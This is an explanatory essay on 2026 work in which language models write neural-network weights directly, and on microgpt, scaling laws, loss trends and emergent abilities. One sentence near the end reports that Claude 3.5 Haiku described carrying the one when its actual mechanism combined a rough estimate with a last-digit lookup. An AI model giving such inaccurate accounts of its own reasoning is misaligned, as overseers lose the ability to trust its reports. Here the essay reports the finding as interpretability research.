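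Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute started to check these results the next day. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they report that three new Breakout networks from Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. They also suspect that the trained network used for comparison was weak. In another study, a well-tuned version of the same training method reached about 679, although the two studies may count points differently. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can write a good Breakout player, but not that writing weights works better than training them.

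Astra might have copied a Breakout network from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's network for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0 on them. When Astra wrote new networks for these versions, they averaged 515 on both, so it must have been working from the rules.

### The program inside the Breakout network

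Only 815 of the original network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and none of them connect to the bricks. The network uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column.

A simplified example shows how weights can hold such a plan. One set of inputs marks the column where the ball will land, and another marks the paddle's column. Each input in the first set has a weight equal to its column number, and each in the second set has a weight equal to the negative of its column number. If the ball will land in column 7 and the paddle is in column 4, the weighted sum is 7 − 4 = 3. A positive sum means "move right", a negative one means "move left", and zero means "stay". Making all the weights much larger turns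 even a difference of one column into a clear decision. The decision units in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000, so they are always fully on or fully off.

If the network contains a program, someone should be able to extract it. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the game's rules to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate the network into Python without running it. Both succeeded within about six minutes, and their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

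Language models could write programs for these tasks before they could write network weights for them. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program for Breakout that scored 580, but the networks it wrote scored only about 31. Astra, released in September, writes networks that score half to two-thirds as much as its own programs. The new skill is mainly translating a known strategy into weights, which compilers such as Tracr could already do for programs written in a special language.

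### Tasks with an exact rule

When a task has an exact rule, a language model can write a network that makes no errors in testing. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write transformers for 13 such tasks, including sorting and multiplication, and revise them after each test. All 26 runs ended with a perfect score on 2,000 new examples.

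One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *A* and *B*. It repeatedly replaces the pair with |*A* − *B*| and the smaller of the two, which leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), and the answer is 6. Each round needs only three artificial neurons, which output zero when their sum is negative. One can compute *A* − *B*, another *B* − *A*, and the third can pass on *A*. Adding the first two outputs gives |*A* − *B*|, and subtracting the first from the third gives the smaller number. The network repeats this 1,000 times, exactly enough for the slowest pairs of numbers up to 999, such as 999 and 1.

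Mehta and colleagues also had a model describe each finished network in at most 200 words. For these tasks, the description was enough for a new session, given only it and the task, to rebuild a network that also scored perfectly.

A perfect test score does not show that a network is correct on untested inputs. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to prove that 15 written networks are exact, and succeeded for 12, each on every input in a stated range. One of the 12, which computes the day of the week for a date, first needed a correction because its writer had set one constant to 4 instead of 5, which made every answer a day off.

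Another network checks card numbers by the Luhn rule. For a 16-digit number, you double every second digit, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add everything up. The number is valid if the total ends in 0. There are 10^16 numbers to check, but their totals can only run from 0 to 144. The proof follows these 145 totals instead of the individual numbers, and it takes a tenth of a second.

The proofs also have to deal with rounding. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) exactly. Most of the written weights are small whole numbers or simple binary fractions, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues could show that no intermediate sum needs rounding. This would be much harder to show for a trained network, whose weights are rarely such simple numbers.

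The same method shows where a network stops being exact. One network finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point on a map of linked points. It gives the starting point a "closeness" of 4,096 and every other point 0. In each round, it subtracts the length of each link from the closeness of the neighbour at the other end, and each point keeps its largest value so far. The distance is 4,096 minus the final closeness. This works up to a distance of 4,096, but since closeness never goes below zero, every longer distance also comes out as 4,096. If all links have length 5, the first error should be at the 820th link (820 × 5 = 4,100), and it was. Earlier tests missed the problem because their maps had at most 200 points.

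Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new tasks with random details, such as calendars with strange week lengths and invented tax schedules, so that the networks written for them would not just be copies of well-known ones. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one network for each task, and 25 were provably exact at the first attempt. The other five, which computed taxes, were accurate to within 11 cents.

### What examples can't teach

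Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove two limits on learning these functions from examples. The first is that gradient descent can't teach a network what to do with an input that is always zero during training, because it changes each weight in proportion to the input that weight multiplies. They trained the day-of-week network, which had a separate input for each possible digit of the century, on dates from 1900 to 2099. It was right for 7% to 15% of dates in other centuries, compared with 14% for guessing. Giving it the century as a single number instead didn't help, since data from two centuries don't determine what happens in the others.

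The second limit applies to checksums like Luhn's. Knowing 15 of a number's 16 digits doesn't help predict whether it is valid, because exactly one of the ten possible values for the remaining digit makes it valid. A learner that has worked out part of the rule therefore gets no sign of progress. If two checksum rules disagree about whether to double the digits in eight positions, the correlation between their answers is only about 0.0000014, so the slope that gradient descent follows is almost the same whichever rule produced the data. After more than 10 million training examples, accuracy on a balanced test was still about 50%.

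This second theorem is about telling apart the members of a large family of rules, so it doesn't prove that training must fail on the Luhn rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also believed that gradient descent couldn't learn to check a completed Sudoku grid, but they withdrew the claim when better-tuned training reached 100% accuracy.

These limits clearly show that a network can express some functions that it can't easily learn from examples. But they are not much of an obstacle to AGI. People learn the Luhn rule by being told it, rather than by working it out from valid card numbers, and a language model can read the rule too.

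### Tasks without a compact rule

Nobody can write a short rule that separates a handwritten 4 from a 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that reads handwritten digits from 28-by-28-pixel images, again in a single reply and without seeing any of the images. In Astra's design, the first layer detects strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second matches them against several hand-drawn forms of each digit.

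| How the digit reader got its numbers | Correct on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Astra wrote the weights (average of three networks) | 50% |
| Each image compared with the average image of each digit | 82% |
| Training on 60,000 images, same network design | 97% |

The written networks did far better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. They recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s, and a few lines of code that average the training images easily beat them. Digit recognition was the only task without a compact rule that Goworek and colleagues tested, but others have since found much the same.

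In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026) chose a field where experts have written a great deal about what to look for. They asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to write small networks that classify X-rays, ultrasound images and CT scans. Each network's score is how often it ranks a random image that belongs to a class above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Over six tasks, Claude's networks averaged 0.719 and Astra's 0.711. The same network scored 0.828 after training on just 256 labelled images.

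A seventh task was to tell from an MRI scan whether the uterus bends forwards or backwards. Astra's networks scored 0.136, far worse than guessing. They relied on the cervical canal appearing in the lower part of the image, which it doesn't in these scans. Reversing their answers would have raised the score to 0.864, above the 0.764 of Claude's networks. But knowing to reverse them would have required labelled images, which written networks are supposed to do without.

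In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026), language models could choose their own design for answering multiple-choice questions about school science. All three models tested built a table of facts. Asked which adaptation helps a bird fly, the first version finds the row "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" and picks "hollow bones". Deleting a row changes about one answer among the 3,530 test questions. The design is much like a small Cyc, except that a language model enters the facts instead of people.

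The result is also like Cyc's. A language model can keep adding facts indefinitely, but in this experiment a lot more writing raised the score by only a few points. After five rounds of revision, the best table answered 54.4% of the questions correctly, up from 50.8% in the first round. Guessing would get about 25%, an ordinary keyword search through the same sentences got about 48%, and a small language model trained in the usual way got 82.1%. On a test covering many other subjects, the tables did no better than chance.

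Ok and Lee found the widest gap with photographs. Claude wrote networks to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, and they classified only 21% to 28% correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.1% when a trained vision network first turned each picture into meaningful pieces, but Ok and Lee credit that result to the vision network. SHRDLU had the same advantage because its database of blocks also gave it meaningful pieces to work with.

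### Twenty unpublished games

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) is the most careful comparison of written weights with programs and with training. Lehmann created 20 puzzle games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and never published them, so no model could have seen a solution. For each game he held back about half of the levels, always including the last one, and half of the visual styles. A language model received the game's source code without the held-back material and had to produce a player for the held-back levels. It could revise the player up to three times after seeing how the player did on the other levels.

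The main test used one fixed network of about 57,000 weights, which Lehmann had designed so that its operations suit grid games and are simple to set by hand. He also let the models design their own networks or write ordinary Python programs. The first three rows of the table give the range for the four strongest models:

| Type of player | Success on held-back levels |
|---|---|
| Python program | 97–100% |
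| Written network of the model's own design | 68–90% |
| Written weights in the fixed network | 33–56% |
| Trained weights in the fixed network | at most 11% |

Astra achieved the 56%. The fixed network can represent better solutions, because it solved 90% of the held-back levels when Lehmann included them in its training. The models had trouble fitting their solutions into the network, especially for harder games. The weights they wrote solved 89% of levels in the easy games, 40% in the medium ones, 27% in the hard ones and none in the hardest. The Python programs solved at least 96% in every group.

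The 11% for trained weights is better evidence that knowing the rules helps greatly than that writing weights beats learning them, because the two sides had different information. As Lehmann points out, the writers read the source code, which states the rules for every level. The trained networks were given only 15 to 30 starting positions per game and had to infer the rest. They failed even on familiar levels when the colours and shapes changed, while a writer can see from the code that colours don't matter.

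The networks that the models designed themselves look very little like trained ones. About 93% of their weights are exactly zero, and 90% of the others are small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks are built from logical operations. For example, multiplying two signals that are each 0 or 1 gives "and", because the product is 1 only if both signals are 1. When Lehmann asked the models for ordinary programs under similar limits on loops and size, the programs solved 91% of the levels, compared with 79% for the networks.

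Lehmann suspects that the models first work out a program and then express it in weights. In all 19 cases where a first-attempt network for the fixed design solved at least half of a game's levels, the same model's first-attempt program did too. Where the program failed, the networks solved only 2%. He admits that this doesn't prove the order of events, because any format harder than a program would produce the same pattern. But this pattern, together with the Python programs that Goworek and colleagues' two models recovered from the Breakout network, makes his explanation very likely.

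### Training a written network

Lehmann tried to improve a rough written network with standard reinforcement learning, but success on the held-back levels fell from 50% to 1%. Most of the damage happened at the start. By the first checkpoint, training had changed the weights by about one part in ten thousand, and random changes of the same size were just as destructive. Even random changes of one part in ten million cut success from 51% to 31%.

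Much of this fragility comes from the exact zeros. Thousands of connections are supposed to carry no signal, and a tiny change to each makes all of them carry some. The network also repeats one of its blocks 128 times for every move, which probably amplifies these unwanted signals. When Lehmann asked for weights that tolerate noise, two of the three models wrote them, but the first training update was also larger for those weights and still ruined the players.

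This isn't true of every task. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had language models write a network of 253 weights that steers a tractor along a path. The written controllers steered a real tractor without human intervention and were a good starting point for gradient descent. Ok and Lee took a written network for sorting news articles and trained it on 100 labelled examples. It reached up to 84.7%, while networks with random starting weights reached at most 63.6%.

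A likely reason for the difference is that steering errors and wrong guesses about an article vary by degree, so training can reduce them gradually. Lehmann's games gave a reward only for finishing a level, so once a small change had broken the player, training had little information about how to repair it. His result also rests mainly on three or four games.

### Crediting the builder or the network

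The Breakout network can do only one thing. If somebody turns the board upside down, it scores nothing and can't adapt. Astra can read the new rules and write another network, so the generality in this experiment belongs to Astra, just as a chess program's knowledge of openings belongs to the people who typed it in.

A network that plays Breakout is hardly evidence for or against the claim that small networks are on the path to AGI, because we would expect this result whether or not the claim is true. The same applies to the proofs that transformers are Turing-complete.

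We learn more about the language models from these experiments. To write those 815 weights, Astra had to understand a game from its code, find a strategy, plan what each unit should do and keep hundreds of numbers consistent without running anything. Models from a few months earlier mostly couldn't do this. Goworek and colleagues think the skill may be a side effect of training on long coding tasks, which would make it a sign of some generality, though they have no direct evidence. The skill is still unreliable. On *WeightBench* (Marasini and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for reading, repairing and writing weights, models can write working controllers from scratch but lack the precision to repair or compress large language models safely.

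Astra is itself a neural network whose weights were trained, not written by hand. Its success is evidence of what training can produce, but not that hand-building, even by a machine, leads to general intelligence.

### Could written networks grow?

Someone who expects more from written weights can answer that the method is only weeks old. In less than a year, models went from barely being able to write a working network to writing good ones. Earlier hand-building projects depended on human labour, while language models keep getting better and cheaper. The digit readers also show that written networks are capable of at least limited perception.

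The best evidence for this view comes from Mehta and colleagues, who had a language model write a program that computes features of photographs, such as edges, colour contrasts and the curvature of outlines. They then used ordinary statistical fitting to predict people's brain activity from these features. In the early visual areas of the brain, the predictions were as accurate as those from AlexNet, a trained vision network from 2012. In later areas, which respond to things like faces and places, they were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.317 against AlexNet's 0.391.

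Mehta and colleagues think the written features fall behind because they are shallow. A trained vision network builds edges into textures, textures into parts and parts into objects over many layers, and nobody knows what most of the units in between should compute. They call programming such deep hierarchies without training an open problem. They also find that current language models combine known ideas instead of inventing new principles.

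Another way to produce weights on demand is to train a network to generate them. *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) argues that such generators often match ordinary fine-tuning with a small fraction of the compute. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes a trained model with 4 billion parameters that turns a plain-language description into weights for a smaller model. It is meant for tasks that are hard to capture in clear rules, such as ranking search results by what the user wants. These systems may well scale further than hand-written weights, but they rely on learning, so they don't support the idea that someone who understands a task can write a large network for it by hand.

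Better scores on games with known rules wouldn't support that idea much either, since a compact program already exists for each of them. Success at perception would be stronger evidence. If language models could write digit readers with no fitted parts that beat the 82% accuracy of the simple averages, and that accuracy approached 97% as the models improved, that would suggest that writing can replace some of what training does. It would be even more impressive if accuracy on photographs kept rising as the models wrote larger and deeper networks.

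The most convincing result would be a language model writing a network that does something the model can't write an ordinary program to do, because the weights would then hold more than a translation of a program. In Lehmann's games, the best written networks came within ten percentage points of the same model's programs, but no model's networks did better than its programs overall.

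## A 200-line language model and what carries over to large ones

Nobody has yet extended hand-written networks into anything like a language model, but the method that does produce language models fits on a few pages. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a 200-line Python program that trains a small language model and generates text with it, without using any machine-learning libraries. In *microgpt*, Karpathy writes that the program contains the full algorithmic content of what is needed and that "everything else is just efficiency."

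Karpathy's model is a transformer with one layer and 4,192 parameters. It learns from a list of about 32,000 first names, and training takes about a minute on a laptop. Once trained, it makes up names such as "karai" and "vialan", and occasionally produces a real one. The model is a toy, but it isn't hand-built, because Karpathy wrote the training procedure and gradient descent set the weights.

### One training step

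*Karpathy's MicroGPT*, a guide to the program, lists six components that every commercial language model also has, including a dataset, a way to split text into tokens and a network. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Here they are the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. The name "emma" gives the program five predictions to practise: the first letter, the three letters after it, and the end of the name. To predict what follows "emm", it does the following:

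1. **Look up the tokens.** Each token has its own list of 16 weights, and so does each position in the name. The program adds the two lists, so the first "m" and the second "m" get different numbers.
2. **Apply attention.** Four attention heads mix in information from the earlier positions.
3. **Process the result.** A small network expands the 16 numbers to 64, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces them to 16 again.
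4. **Predict.** The program computes a score for each of the 27 tokens and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.
5. **Measure the error.** The error, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. If the model gave "a" a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. At 20% it would be 1.61.
6. **Update the weights.** The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. For "a" this is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90, so raising its score lowers the loss. For every other token the slope is positive. The program works backwards from these slopes to a slope for each of the 4,192 weights, and changes each weight a little.

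For each update, the program averages the loss over all the predictions in one name. It makes 1,000 updates, so it trains on only about 3% of the list. The loss starts near 3.3, which is what a model gets if it assigns equal probability to all 27 tokens, and falls to about 2.37. A loss of 2.37 is equivalent to choosing at random among about 11 tokens.

### Is everything else just efficiency?

GPT-3 is a convenient comparison because OpenAI published its size:

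| | microgpt | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 96 |
| Parameters | 4,192 | 175 billion |
| Tokens processed in training | about 7,000 | 300 billion |
| Arithmetic operations in training | about 2 × 10^8 | about 3 × 10^23 |

If Karpathy's program takes a minute for its 2 × 10^8 operations, it would need about three billion years for GPT-3's, even on a laptop with enough memory. His remark is fair about what is possible in principle, but most of the work of making language models practical went into the efficiency he leaves out.

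Some of the differences, such as the choice of training data, aren't about efficiency. A short passage of microgpt loads the data, and the program would be the same if the file contained encyclopaedia articles instead of names. But the choice of data matters a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training texts from each year between 2019 and 2025 with model designs from each of those years, and tested the resulting models on fairly easy questions. Over the period, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The models were small by current standards, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

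Developers also continue training a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. They train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems or completing tasks. microgpt includes only pretraining.

Nobody could have predicted from the program's code what a larger version would do. The code specifies how the weights change in response to text, but the model's abilities depend on the resulting weights, which nobody can work out without doing the training. OpenAI published code for GPT-2 in 2019, and GPT-3 had nearly the same design. Someone who had studied that code would have known almost every operation GPT-3 would perform, but would have had little reason to expect that it could learn a new task from a few examples in its input.

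Adding even a second layer can make a new mechanism possible. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in the text and "Mr" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed "Mr" last time and predicts "Dursley". In the usual arrangement, a head in one layer first records at each position which token came before it, and a head in a later layer uses those records. microgpt has only one layer, so it can't do this. The number of layers is a single number in the code, and nothing in the code indicates that changing it from 1 to 2 allows a new mechanism.

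The program's short length doesn't show that AGI must be simple, nor does the fact that it only predicts the next token show that language models can't reason. The same 200 lines would run the same way however capable large models turned out to be.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can use small models to estimate how well a large one will predict text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) reviews the evidence that loss, a measure of prediction error, falls along a power law as developers increase a model's size, training data or computing. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

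In 2022 a group at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, most of them small, and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

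DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss came from the third term, so Gopher was too large for its data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens would take about as much computing, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. DeepMind built this model and named it Chinchilla. It was more than four times the size of the largest model used in the fit, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

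The Chinchilla results corrected an earlier extrapolation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws implying that with ten times the computing, developers should make the model over five times larger but use less than twice as much data. According to the Chinchilla results, both should grow about threefold. The two groups agreed that loss falls smoothly, but the first gave developers poor advice about how to divide their computing between model size and data.

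The Chinchilla formula also needed correcting. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted it in 2024 and got a loss floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. Such corrections matter more the further one extrapolates. This one hardly affects a prediction for a model like Chinchilla, but it reduces the improvement still available beyond Chinchilla from about 0.25 to 0.16.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss using smaller training runs that took at most a ten-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4.

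### Loss in 2026

According to the Chinchilla formula, giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the computing, would lower its loss from 1.94 to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computing would lower it only to 1.75. If developers keep multiplying their computing at a steady rate and change nothing else, loss should therefore fall more and more slowly.

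The opposite has happened at OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the log-perplexity, or average loss, of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster.

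This doesn't refute the scaling laws, which describe what happens when developers enlarge a model and keep their methods the same. METR's graph plots loss against dates. Better data or a better design moves a company onto a new scaling curve, so the graph mixes the effect of scale with the effect of everything the company learned in the meantime.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that METR should have considered a more mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated in the meantime at once.

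The earlier record fits that account. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So the slow rate before 2026 partly reflects a stall. If the company has been catching up, the fast rate should drop once the backlog is used up, whereas it should hold or rise if AI is increasingly responsible. There is less than a year of data, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

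The measurements may also be imperfect. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because the test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change would have hidden some of the progress made at that time if nobody corrected for it.

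### Why a predicted loss is not a predicted ability

OpenAI's post connects particular levels of loss with particular abilities. The middle column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token:

| Loss | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
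| 0.76 (a 2026 model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Unknown |

Nobody would guess the third column from the first two. OpenAI acknowledges that it wasn't at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. It expects further transformative abilities in the last row but doesn't know what they will be.

One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any given ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard sum, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the correct answer from 1% to 99%. That improvement lowers its average loss by less than 0.0005.

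Another reason is that developers can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic's own models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of loss with an index of abilities that Anthropic uses:

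| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but has a lower index than o1. Similarly, the index rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet while their loss hardly changed.

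### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, a large model could have abilities nobody predicted even if its loss fell exactly as forecast.

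Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, which counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per digit it solves 11%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to produce whole answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the curves for arithmetic became smooth.

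Defenders of emergence can answer that the strict score is often the one that matters, since one false step invalidates a proof. Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even when the score gave partial credit.

Pachocki's account of 2026 supports the defenders' practical point. For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics. When it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76, solutions arrived one after another. Progress on the individual steps of a proof may well have been gradual, and Mowshowitz warns that the lower loss may not have caused the jump, because everything else about the models was improving too. But no published forecast from smaller models put the jump where it occurred.

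Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the examples that started the dispute. But their explanation helps with forecasting only if someone knows in advance which smooth quantity to measure and what level of it is enough. Both are easy to identify for ten-digit answers, but nobody knows them for proving a famous conjecture or for general intelligence.

### Rotations in small and large networks

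Researchers also hope that mechanisms carry over from small networks to large ones. The best-studied case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, 100 + 50 gives 37.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned this task from 30% of the possible pairs. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle with 113 steps and adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other. It scores each possible answer *c* by a cosine that is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b*. The five-parameter adder scores answers the same way, but this network learned the method in training.

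One circle isn't enough, because its steps are so small that the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998. On a circle with steps 41 times as large, that neighbour scores −0.65. The network adds the scores from several such circles, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

This network is also relevant to the dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly. During training it first memorised its examples and failed on all other pairs. Much later, it fairly abruptly began to get those right too. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotations had been forming gradually well before the scores improved. They could measure this only because they already knew which mechanism to look for.

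Small networks can learn different methods for modular addition. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that a modest change to a network's design can lead it to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Someone who had studied only one of these networks might have wrongly concluded that all networks use its method.

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how three large language models, with 6 to 8 billion parameters, add numbers below 100. These models also place numbers on circles, but the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, which suits decimal numbers. On the circle of 10, for instance, 36 and 46 are at the same point because they end in the same digit. There is also a straight-line component that grows with the number, so the whole arrangement is a helix. The small network does not need this component, because its numbers wrap around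 and none is really larger than another.

The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network produces a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, much like looking up an entry in an addition table. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the usual school method of carrying the one.

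In 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues presented work showing that the models they examined relied even less on a single method. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and together they produce the correct answer. This may partly describe the same mechanism in different terms, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number also roughly detects a position on a circle.

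The small networks were therefore a good source of hypotheses, and without them researchers might not have thought to look for circles. But researchers would have been wrong to assume that a large model uses the small network's method unchanged. Adding two-digit numbers is also a tiny part of what language models do, and for most of their other abilities, nobody has a small network whose mechanism is worth looking for in a large one.

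### When to extrapolate from small systems

The successful forecasts of loss met three conditions, and without them a prediction about a larger system is little better than the first-step fallacy:

- The small and large systems belong to the same family, with the same basic design, the same kind of data and the same training method.
- Researchers have measured several sizes, so they can see a trend.
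- The quantity they are predicting changes smoothly with size.

To meet the first condition, models must be tested on the same text and split it into the same tokens. Otherwise, their losses are not comparable. Microsoft had OpenAI's test text and tokens, so it could compare its MAI-2 base model, which had a loss of 0.819, with OpenAI's models. The models in METR's graph share a test, but their designs and data changed over four years. Extending that graph's line to 2028 is therefore riskier than predicting how a model ten times larger will perform when the method is unchanged.

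Testing at a single model size can mislead even about which design is better. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help only in large models and do little, or even harm, in small ones. In his invented example, a design saves about 10% of the compute in a small training run but three quarters of it in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who tested it only on something like microgpt would probably discard it.

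microgpt itself can meet the conditions, as anyone can change its size and data, train it again and plot the losses. That would give a scaling law for names. It wouldn't predict GPT-3's loss, because names are a different kind of data, and it would say nothing about in-context learning or mathematics.

Hand-built models usually fail all three conditions. Enlarging SHRDLU would have largely meant writing a different program, and nobody found a measure of Cyc's intelligence that rose steadily with the number of assertions. The five-parameter adder has no larger version, because any extra weights would either do nothing or do something new that the designer had to devise.
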